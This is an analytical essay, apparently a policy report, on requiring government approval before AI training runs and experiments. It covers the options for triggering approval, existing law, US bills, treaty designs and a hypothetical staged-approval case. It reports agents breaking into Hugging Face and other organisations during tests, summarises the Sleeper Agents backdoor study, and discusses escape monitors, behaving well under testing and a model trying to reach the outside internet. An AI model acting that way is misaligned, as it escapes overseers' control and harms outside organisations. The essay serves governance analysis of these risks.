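A capability trigger would apply when a model passes a test, such as breaking into a realistic computer network without help. It would cover a dangerous small model that a compute threshold misses and exempt a large one that is harmless. The US government uses this kind of trigger in its voluntary scheme, under the White House's June 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' cyber abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models".

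Test results usually arrive too late for prior approval of the training run, because nobody can test a model before it exists. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a model's abilities may be indeterminate until training ends, and perhaps afterwards. They also warn that if dangerous findings triggered the approval requirement, developers would have a reason not to look for them.

Officials could partly solve the timing problem by testing the previous model. If it came close to the limit, its successor would need approval before training began. Officials could also test the new model at each pause in a staged training run. Neither method would reliably catch an ability that appeared suddenly, or one that testers failed to bring out. Making the tests compulsory for every large developer would at least prevent developers from avoiding the approval requirement by not testing.

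### The kind of experiment

An authority could instead list the activities that need approval, as the American select agent rules do for certain experiments. Three plausible entries are deliberately training a model in a dangerous skill, using AI to automate AI research, and testing agents with live access to the internet. Developers know what they intend to do before they begin, so such a list suits prior approval well. It also covers experiments that need very little computation.

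A list of experiments that need approval works only if the experiments are described honestly and accurately. A rule about live internet access would have covered the agent that entered the Australian Medicare portal, if its work counted as a test. It would have missed the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had described that environment as highly isolated. The list would therefore have to include tests in which a capable agent could reach the internet if isolation failed.

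Automating AI research is the hardest entry to define. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), leading models already write some of their own internal code. A rule that covered every use of a coding assistant would apply to routine work across the whole industry. A narrower rule might apply when agents choose, run and evaluate experiments on new training methods without a person approving each one. But companies would shift to working this way gradually, so licensing a company's procedure might be more practical than licensing each experiment.

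### The size of the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate companies. In their sample wording, the rules would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general AI research in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. Officials can check spending from accounts before any run begins, and the threshold should need updating less often than a limit on FLOP.

This trigger covers dangers that do not come from any single model. A company might guard a valuable training method badly, or fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its safety systems. It might also combine two models that are fairly harmless on their own, such as a skilled agent that knows little biology and a weaker model trained on dangerous biological data.

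But the size of a developer says little about which of its experiments are risky, and a small company can do something dangerous with a model it has downloaded. The four projects below show how differently the triggers work:

| Project | More than 10²⁵ FLOP? | Dangerous capability? | Listed kind of experiment? | Large developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large company trains a general model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes | Unknown until testing | No | Yes |
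| A start-up uses 10²² FLOP to make a downloaded model better at hacking | No, unless the original training counts | Probably, once training has worked | Yes | No |
| A large company lets agents develop new training methods in small runs | No | Depends on the agents | Yes | Yes |
| A university tests an existing agent on the live internet | No | Depends on the agent | Yes | No |

What a law covers depends as much on how it combines its triggers as on which ones it uses. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has proposed rules that would apply only to developers that build very large models and have either more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. The start-up and the university would be exempt because a developer must meet both the model-size test and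 one of the financial tests. A law that required approval for either a very large run or a listed experiment would cover all four projects.

The second approach seems better for prior approval, as long as the list is short. Company size is more useful for general duties that have to apply all year, such as protecting models from theft.

### How far AI experiments resemble gain-of-function research

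A virologist who makes a flu virus more contagious and an engineer who trains a model to break into computers both create a hazard on purpose. Each understands their own plan better than the officials who judge it, and an accident or theft can spread the hazard far beyond the building.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Most biologists never need to make a virus more contagious, whereas AI developers produce dangerous skills in their ordinary work. A model that gets better at repairing software usually also gets better at finding security flaws in it. If a government copied the American pathogen policy of 2026 and refused to fund or permit any work likely to make a model more harmful, it might stop most development of programming tools.

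Unlike a virus, a model also does nothing until somebody runs it on a suitable computer, and its developer can switch it off and delete it, as long as no copy has left. But capable agents can look for flaws in their enclosure, which a virus cannot do, so a successful test with last year's model is poor evidence that the same enclosure will hold this year's.

The evidence of harm also differs. Pandemics have killed millions of people, so virologists know roughly what a bad outcome looks like. Baker Botts noted in November 2026 that none of the incidents disclosed by leading AI laboratories had caused a billion dollars of damage or widespread deaths. Supporters of approval can reply that waiting for such an incident defeats the purpose of requiring approval, but they rely on forecasts much more than virologists do.

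Safety researchers sometimes have to create the dangerous behaviour they want to study. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. The hidden behaviour survived standard safety training, and one method taught models to conceal it better. The team could establish this only because it had planted the behaviour and knew when it should appear. If an ordinary model showed no such behaviour after safety training, the training might have removed it, or it might never have been there.

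Testers have a similar reason to remove a model's safeguards. A model's refusal to help with a cyberattack doesn't show whether it could help if someone stole it and removed its refusals. To find out, testers may have to train the model both to stop refusing and to be better at cyberattacks.

A flat ban on creating hazards would stop this research too. Matching the controls to the model's capability would be more sensible. Researchers can often study deception in a weak model, just as virologists can put a mutation into a weakened virus, and a standing permit should be enough for that. The results may not carry over to a much more capable model, so some experiments will need a strong one. Those experiments deserve individual review, and someone outside the team should test the model's isolation.

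### What existing law requires before an experiment

No European or American law requires a developer to get an authority's approval before an internal training run. China's research ethics rules come closest, but the developer's own committee makes the first decision.

| Law or policy | Duty before an internal training run | Can an authority refuse the run? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, if the model is intended for the market | No |
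| California's SB 53 | Large developers must have published a safety framework, which also covers internal use | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Broadly similar to California's | No |
| US executive order of June 2026 | None | No |
| US export controls | None at home, but some exports of advanced chips need a licence | No, though it can refuse the chips |
| China's rules on public AI services | None until the service is open to the public | No |
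| China's rules on research ethics | Approval by the institution's ethics committee, and a second review for listed work | Possibly, for listed work |

Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes models made solely for scientific research. It also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, but the Act does cover testing in real-world conditions. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents.

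The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself. Fines for inadequate safeguards can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

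In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations in the same way. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. A company can argue that it was testing an unreleased model in a closed environment, which falls under the research exclusion in Article 2. The Commission can answer that a test is no longer closed once the model breaks into another organisation's computers, and that the duty to assess systemic risks includes risks that arise during development.

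On 6 November the Commission sent both companies specific questions about the incidents, including how many had happened and which had occurred in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had filed incident reports but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that formal investigations might begin in December or January, and that the Commission could treat the breaches as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If that argument succeeds, companies will have to take more care over their experiments, but they will still not need permission to start one.

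Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to summarize for the state their assessments of risks from using models internally. They must also report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York will require incident reports within 72 hours.

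OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats Illinois's SB 315, along with these two, as a foundation for federal law. The duties it would carry over include risk evaluations, yearly audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection, but not a requirement to get permission to train a model.

Under the June executive order, a developer may volunteer a model for federal government testing up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order specifies that this scheme does not authorise compulsory licensing for developing or releasing AI models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that officials finished the detailed testing framework in August but had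 not published it by September.

In October three federal agencies issued ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling incidents in training and testing. The agencies advise companies to restrict agents to an approved list of network connections, test the controls beforehand and check that shutdown mechanisms work before restarting. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that permission comes from the company's own senior leaders, and that training should start or resume only if they are satisfied with the risk.

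Export controls require a government's advance permission to move chips, not to run experiments on them. An official who refuses a shipment to China may prevent a training run there without examining the run. A company in California that already owns its chips needs no export licence to use them there.

China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require many providers of services to the public to pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. The rules exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public.

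China's rules on research ethics, in force since December 2023, reach further into development. An institution's ethics committee must approve sensitive research before it begins. For a short list of projects, a panel of experts arranged by the authorities then reviews the committee's decision. The list includes models that can sway public opinion, which could plausibly cover large language models, and highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety is at stake. It does not mention hacking or automated AI research. Outsiders cannot easily tell how often AI companies submit ordinary training runs to this procedure.

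### Bills before the US Congress

Several American bills would go further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would prohibit systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written rules and a process for reviewing models (Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). Developers would then need the government's approval, in the form of a permit, before training advanced models, and the agency could adjust the threshold over time (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*).

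The FRONTIER Act, introduced in June, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or internal use in an emergency. The Secretary would first have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains. Such an order could halt a training run already under way, but developers would not need approval to start one.

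Anthropic's draft bill would give officials less power. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, and could do so only if there was a foreseeable risk that the model would soon kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage. Requiring a judge's approval would protect companies from arbitrary orders but slow the government's response.

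None of these proposals has become law. In early December, AP found no clear consensus in Congress on the core ideas. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### The dispute over licensing

Carpenter and Ezell define *approval regulation* as a system in which a regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether the next step may go ahead. They argue that the power to require tests and the power to approve strengthen each other. A drug company that needs approval tests more than it otherwise would and follows the regulator's methods. It also has a reason to behave well over many years, because its future profits depend on products that the regulator has not yet approved.

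OpenAI supports a compulsory federal evaluation of the most capable models before public release, but says officials should recommend changes and not "approve or block deployments". If the evaluators miss their deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Under a British chemical licence, nobody may begin while an application is unanswered. The chemical rule is safer for a training run that might do irreversible harm, because when officials are slow it delays the applicant instead of exposing the public to the risk.

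The US Select Agent Program is evidence that a government can license high-risk research before any product exists. Laboratories that hold listed pathogens must register, have their staff pass FBI checks and accept inspections, regardless of who funds them. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023) reports that by 2016 the programme had suspended or revoked about ten registrations, when roughly 300 laboratories were registered. By late 2021 the programme had also prevented about ten potentially hazardous experiments.

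These figures show that officials were willing to say no, but not how many accidents the refusals prevented. The favourable judgement of the licensing process comes partly from interviews with three former officials of the agency that helps to run it. The programme covers only pathogens already known to be dangerous, so it largely misses viruses that researchers might make more dangerous. A list of forbidden AI capabilities could have the same gap.

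Carpenter and Ezell point out that the main expense in drug regulation is the testing that precedes the decision. For AI, the delay could matter more. A 30-day review would last longer than the 17-day training run in the earlier example. A company could submit its plan while it was still preparing the data, but a change of method halfway through the run would be harder to submit in advance.

Preparing applications for approval would burden small companies more than large ones. An application that cost $5 million to prepare would take 0.5% of a $1 billion research budget, but 10% of a $50 million one. A high threshold would exempt most small companies, and Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten firms in the United States that develop the most advanced systems. A list of dangerous experiments would still affect small companies, so the government should keep the forms short and perhaps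 pay for outside testing.

**Open models.** Some developers publish their models' parameters so that anyone can download and run them. These developers cannot monitor every user or shut down every copy, so a licence that required either would in effect ban open models. Open models have benefits. For example, Hugging Face needed one to investigate the attack on its systems when commercial models refused to help. But publication cannot be undone, which makes it an unusually good point to require approval. It is much harder to control what people do with the model afterwards, because a small group can retrain it on a few chips that no inspector will find.

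**Expertise.** The US federal centre that tests AI models receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* reported that, in November 2026, the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. One director lasted only a few days. Anderson-Samways and Acharya found that federal pathogen inspectors mostly had adequate knowledge, but expected AI specialists to be harder to hire.

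Better pay would not solve the deeper problem Carpenter and Ezell raise, that the harms of an AI system are harder to anticipate than those of a drug. Drug regulators know where to look for most kinds of harm, such as liver damage, and can estimate from trials how likely they are. There is no comparable list of what can go wrong with a new AI system, and the danger may depend on other companies' software or on how users combine several models. An AI authority could ask for a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a specified activity is acceptably safe under stated conditions, but it would still need people who could recognise a bad one.

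In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that American courts would probably accept approval rules for training and release, even if some of the software counts as constitutionally protected speech. Congress would have to pass a statute first, because existing agencies lack the authority. Requiring researchers to keep findings secret would be much harder to defend in court, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

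Mark and Scher also fear that the normal procedure for writing federal rules would be too slow for AI. A statute could help by specifying which kinds of experiment need approval and letting the agency update the technical tests without repeating the whole procedure. Because there are only a handful of leading developers, even a small office could review their largest runs and a few dangerous experiments each year. It could not review every change to every model, and a law requiring this would probably lead to long queues or to applications being approved unread.

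## Proposals for dividing control of AI experiments between a treaty and states

A national office that reviews dangerous AI experiments can refuse a company's project, but the company might then run it abroad. No treaty yet limits training runs or specifies who must approve them. Researchers who have drafted possible agreements disagree most about whether to trust national authorities with that approval.

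### Certifying a country's regulator

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes leaving decisions about companies to national regulators. States would agree on minimum standards and create an International AI Organization to check whether each country met them. The organization would certify countries, not companies or projects.

Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. Suppose a country licenses AI experiments, but its regulator has three staff and has never refused an application. The organisation could withdraw the country's certificate, and its AI companies would lose foreign customers until the government fixed the problem.

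States usually have to act together to punish a breach, and each is tempted to leave it to the others. Trager and colleagues suggest making the ban on imports from uncertified countries a condition of certification, so that a country that kept buying from one would risk its own certificate. States that wanted to ignore a breach would then have to agree to ignore it together.

This design resembles split governance. Only domestic regulators would need to see a company's secrets, and they could respond quickly to a violation. The organisation could offer to monitor companies on behalf of countries without enough experts.

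However, certification applies to the regulator in general, so the standards would also have to require regulators to count harm abroad. The trade ban would be hard to apply to some goods. If an engineer used an uncertified model to design a gearbox, nothing in the gearbox would show it. Importers might also hesitate to cut off the United States, because they would lose access to many of the best models.

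The plan also covers only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues expected military agreements to take longer and thought civilian rules could serve as a trial for them. In the meantime, a government could avoid the rules by moving an experiment into a military laboratory.

### A ban, with foreign inspectors below it

The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives national authorities much less power. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to stop anyone from building an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Their limits depend on the computation used:

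| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance, approved methods only, and written permission from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned, with the same possible exceptions |

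The upper limit was already below the leading models of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

In the middle band, the American and Chinese inspectors must both be at the data centre, and either can refuse permission for a run. A British company would need the consent of two foreign governments, and an American company would need a Chinese official's signature. This is international review by two states, not split governance. Neither power has to trust the other's regulator, but Article IV does not limit the grounds for refusal. An inspector could block a run to protect a company at home, although the other side could retaliate.

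A new technical body would see all the training code and data before a run began. If monitoring later revealed worrying abilities, it could order a pause. But the United States and China could each veto the body's decisions. Read literally, this rule would let China cancel a pause in a Chinese training run. The body would therefore have less power to stop a run than to prevent it from starting. Exempting pauses from the veto could fix this.

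The draft would also require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility. At full speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and about two years to perform 10²⁴. Moving AI chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval, whereas the chemical treaty requires only notice when one member ships nerve agent to another.

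The head of the technical body could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. This would be much faster than adding the Novichok agents to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took 19 months.

The draft also restricts research, because better training methods would erode these limits. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Scher and colleagues cite, the 16-chip limit would have to drop to about five chips after one year, two after the second and less than one after the third. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, and Scher and colleagues consider such monitoring morally undesirable. They would therefore stop research that makes general AI more capable or undermines verification, while allowing work on narrow applications. They concede that restricting research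 is "controversial and normally a bad idea".

The draft lets people keep using models that already exist. That was easier to defend in 2025 than after the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Scher and colleagues recognise that once a model could cause a catastrophe through ordinary use, governments would have to control its use too, which would be more invasive. No model has caused such a catastrophe yet, but a treaty negotiated now would start with more capable models than the drafters had in mind.

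The two designs differ from each other more than either differs from the chemical treaty:

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Trager and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits? | The States Parties | States, through common minimum standards | The agreement, with changes subject to American and Chinese vetoes |
| Who approves a project? | The national authority | The national regulator | American and Chinese inspectors |
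| Who checks? | National officials and OPCW inspectors | Regulators check companies, and the new organisation checks countries | The technical body, with separate American and Chinese checks |
| What follows a breach? | A request to fix it, loss of rights or referral to the UN | Loss of access to certified markets | Diplomacy and sanctions, then action to disrupt the project |

### When the limits should end

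A cap on training becomes harder to justify if researchers solve the problems that prompted it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how earlier treaties, including those on nuclear weapons, warships and the ozone layer, handled this issue. None specified conditions that would end the whole treaty. They mostly dealt with a state that wanted to leave early.

Finke recommends a fixed period of limits, during which a new organisation set up at the start would work out when AI development could safely continue. States could then raise the cap in steps. A fixed period with no conditions would be simpler, but companies that expected the limits to lapse could spend the last year preparing for a race.

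A council of experts could decide when to raise the cap, but governments might not accept its judgement. One government might worry most about unemployment and another about losing control of AI. Finke considers giving the council narrower questions, such as whether researchers can prove mathematically that a system meets certain safety requirements. The answers would be easier to verify, but a proof about one system might leave out the danger that matters most.

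States could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose this period because the fastest-built leading AI data centre took about four months to complete. If a country outside the agreement began building one, members would have time to leave and stay ahead. But a member planning to leave could build its data centre first, within the rules, and give notice once it was finished. The others would then have four months to catch up. Requiring members to declare large data centres during construction would give the others more warning.

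In the scenario Finke assumes, no state can switch off another's chips, and the main reason to comply is the damage a breach would do to a country's reputation. That may deter a state that expects to gain little by cheating, but it seems too weak to deter a government that believes a few months' lead in AI would be decisive.

### An invented case: training a model to repair software

In a hypothetical example, Britain has joined an AI treaty with split governance, and a British company wants to train one of the world's most capable models to repair software.

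The company plans to train the model with reinforcement learning, using 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP on 5,000 H100s. The model will have tools for writing and running code inside a sealed environment. Because the chips will often wait for the model's code to finish, they will average 20% of their top speed, and the training will take about 23 days.

The treaty bans training a model to attack computers without their owners' consent. It also caps reinforcement learning at 10²⁵ FLOP per project and requires an outside team to test the environment before a model with tools trains in it. The project is well below the cap. Compliance with the ban is harder to check, because skill at repairing software carries over to hacking. The British authority asks for a sample of the training tasks and finds that every task in it involves fixing faults in the company's own copies of programs.

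**Safety case.** The company claims that the model will not reach any computer outside the environment, and that if it tries, the run will stop within a minute. Its file contains:

- a map of every connection to the environment, with the results of attempts to break out
- tests of the monitoring software, which keeps its records on a machine the model cannot reach
- rules on who may copy the trained model, and a ban on using it inside the company until outsiders have tested it

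The company also lists the conditions its claim depends on. For example, if engineers change the environment, they must test it again before training continues.

Reviewers with no stake in the company find that a server supplying software packages is connected to the internet. The company disconnects the server and copies the packages into the environment instead.

The reviewers also object to the monitoring tests. The company staged 50 escape attempts, and the software caught them all. But software that misses 6% of attempts would still have about a 5% chance of catching 50 in a row. If the model made 20 attempts during training, the chance that such software would miss at least one is

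1 − 0.94²⁰ ≈ 71%

The reviewers ask for 600 staged attempts. Software that missed 0.5% of attempts would have about a 5% chance of catching all 600, and about a 10% chance of missing at least one of the model's 20 attempts. The reviewers write some of the new attempts themselves, because the company's attempts may have been too easy to spot.

**Notice to other states.** Thirty days before training begins, the authority sends other governments a summary of the project's purpose, size, dates and stop conditions, but not its training method. The other governments can comment but cannot block the project. One government asks how a hospital abroad could find out who was attacking it. Hugging Face could not at first identify its attacker in July 2026. The authority requires the company to register the network addresses its computers use and to staff a contact point day and night.

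**Staged permission.** The first stage covers 1% of the computation and takes about six hours. The next three cover 9%, 30% and 60%, and take roughly two, seven and 14 days. After each of the first three stages, only the testers may run the model until the authority approves the next stage. If each review takes four days, the project takes 35 days instead of 23.

Three days into the third stage, the model tries to connect to an outside address. The monitoring software halts training within seconds, and the company reports the attempt that day. The authority alerts the contact points in other states. Investigators find that an engineer had reconnected the package server to fix a fault and had not retested the environment, which broke a condition of the company's own safety case.

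The authority suspends its permission until reviewers have retested the environment. The company must also restart from the model it saved after the second stage, because the later version might be more likely to look for a way out again if doing so had helped it complete tasks.

Under the certification plan, the same British authority would have made these decisions, and the international organisation would have judged Britain's system as a whole. Under the draft from Scher and colleagues, the project would be illegal, because it would use 20 times the computation allowed for further training of an existing model. A version with 5 × 10²² FLOP could go ahead if the American and Chinese inspectors both signed.

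### What the transfer to AI assumes

The hypothetical case ends well because the company told the truth, the experiment posed a kind of danger that software could detect, and the government was in no hurry. More generally, applying split governance to AI depends on five assumptions.

The first premise, that states can define useful limits, seems sound enough to build on. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they limit computation instead and call their numbers guesses. A defender could reply that the chemical treaty's 100-gram threshold is crude too. Rough limits can still work if governments revise them quickly and add a short list of dangerous experiments that need approval at any size.

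Officials must also be able to judge a project's risk beforehand. Scher and colleagues doubt they can, because nobody, including regulators, knows how to align a very advanced AI with human values. In the invented case, the British reviewers could avoid that problem by judging the model's environment rather than its goals. Their method would be less convincing for a model that could persuade an engineer to reconnect the server, or behave well whenever it recognised a test. Good behaviour in earlier stages is weaker evidence of safety when the model is more capable.

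The third premise is that people can respond in time. Automatic stops and staged permission can help inside a laboratory, but neither would recover a stolen model. Governments may also have little time to respond if a state abandons the treaty. Scher and colleagues admit that leaving AI chips in existence could let a country break out quickly, whereas rebuilding the industry from nothing might take a decade or more. They hope that verification and a strong will to enforce the rules would be enough.

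Fourth, states must be able to find hidden work. Outsiders can mostly find data centres with around 10,000 H100s, but the draft forbids undeclared clusters of more than 16. A secret cluster of 1,000, which falls between these sizes, would cost around $31 million at 2025 prices and could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month at 40% of top speed. Sales records and whistleblowers might expose it, but perhaps not within a month. The premise is therefore reasonable for the largest projects but doubtful for smaller ones, including most research on algorithms.

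The fifth premise, that national authorities will judge honestly, is hardest to accept in the case of the countries with the most advanced AI. Their governments regard AI as a source of military and economic power, and may want the experiment that their officials are supposed to assess. Certification would put pressure on smaller countries. Foreign inspectors would do more to restrain the United States and China, but giving them a veto would take the final decision away from the national authority. Split governance could leave that decision with the authority if other states had the right to see the file and test the environment themselves. A government that wanted to approve the project could still ignore their findings, but it would have to do so openly.

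### Prohibition, voluntary promises and no slowdown

People who favour a full prohibition think that case-by-case approval is too weak for a danger that could be permanent. An authority that caught nine out of ten projects capable of destroying humanity would still have failed. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI outperformed people at every task. Such surveys show that the worry is common among experts, but they do not measure the risk. Finke also lists a 2023 plan by Miotti and Wasil among the proposals to limit AI development.

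Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a ban has major drawbacks: people would lose the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, and governments could misuse the powers to track chips and researchers. They reply that without a halt, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology ever made. This concern is serious but depends on superintelligence being close and on someone being able to control it.

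A treaty can combine a ban with national approval, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. An AI treaty could ban the most dangerous training runs and let national authorities decide whether to allow the rest. Supporters of a ban and supporters of national approval would still disagree about which runs to ban.

Companies can make voluntary commitments much sooner than states can negotiate a treaty, and the White House accord of 29 September 2026 relies on them. These commitments may be useful for testing procedures that a law could later require. Companies also know their own systems best. But a voluntary promise does not give an official the power to refuse an experiment, and it is weakest when keeping it would let a competitor get ahead.

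Opponents of any slowdown fear exactly that kind of loss, but between countries. President Donald Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he thinks this would help China catch up. Scher and colleagues partly agree, estimating that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. This is a good argument against an American pause while China continues. It is much weaker against limits that bind both countries, provided each can check the other. Trump also objects to international rules as such. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", though he added that the technology needs watching. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, his administration's term for AI.)

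### What the United States and China have agreed

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on 20 September 2026 that the United States had proposed a system for notifying China of AI incidents that could affect national security. The Associated Press report *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026) describes the proposal as part of the preparations for Xi Jinping's visit to the White House. During the visit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up an alert channel and continue talks. The White House announced that the two countries' new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

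On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two governments to use the dialogue to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He expected the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen the following week to advance the talks.

The presidents discussed AI when they met on 19 November. China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* noted that day that officials still had to settle the details of the alert channel. No public reports appear to describe a separate session of the dialogue in November, so it is unclear whether the promised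 exchange took place outside the summit.

The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) points out that he did not explain what they would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. The guardrails could be anything from shared testing advice to a binding limit. The announcement is still notable because Trump had insisted that regulation would help China.

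Bessent later told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed to always keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that the governments have not explained which decisions it covers or how they would monitor it. Without those details, neither country could show that the other had broken the agreement.

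The alert channel is the most concrete result so far. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The choice matters because the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal would have met Triolo's test if it had happened in the US or China, but probably not Chan's.

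Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own major AI companies report serious incidents. In the United States, only state laws require this so far, and the reports go to the states. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. An alert channel would notify each side of some accidents, but it would not limit any experiment or require either government to approve one.
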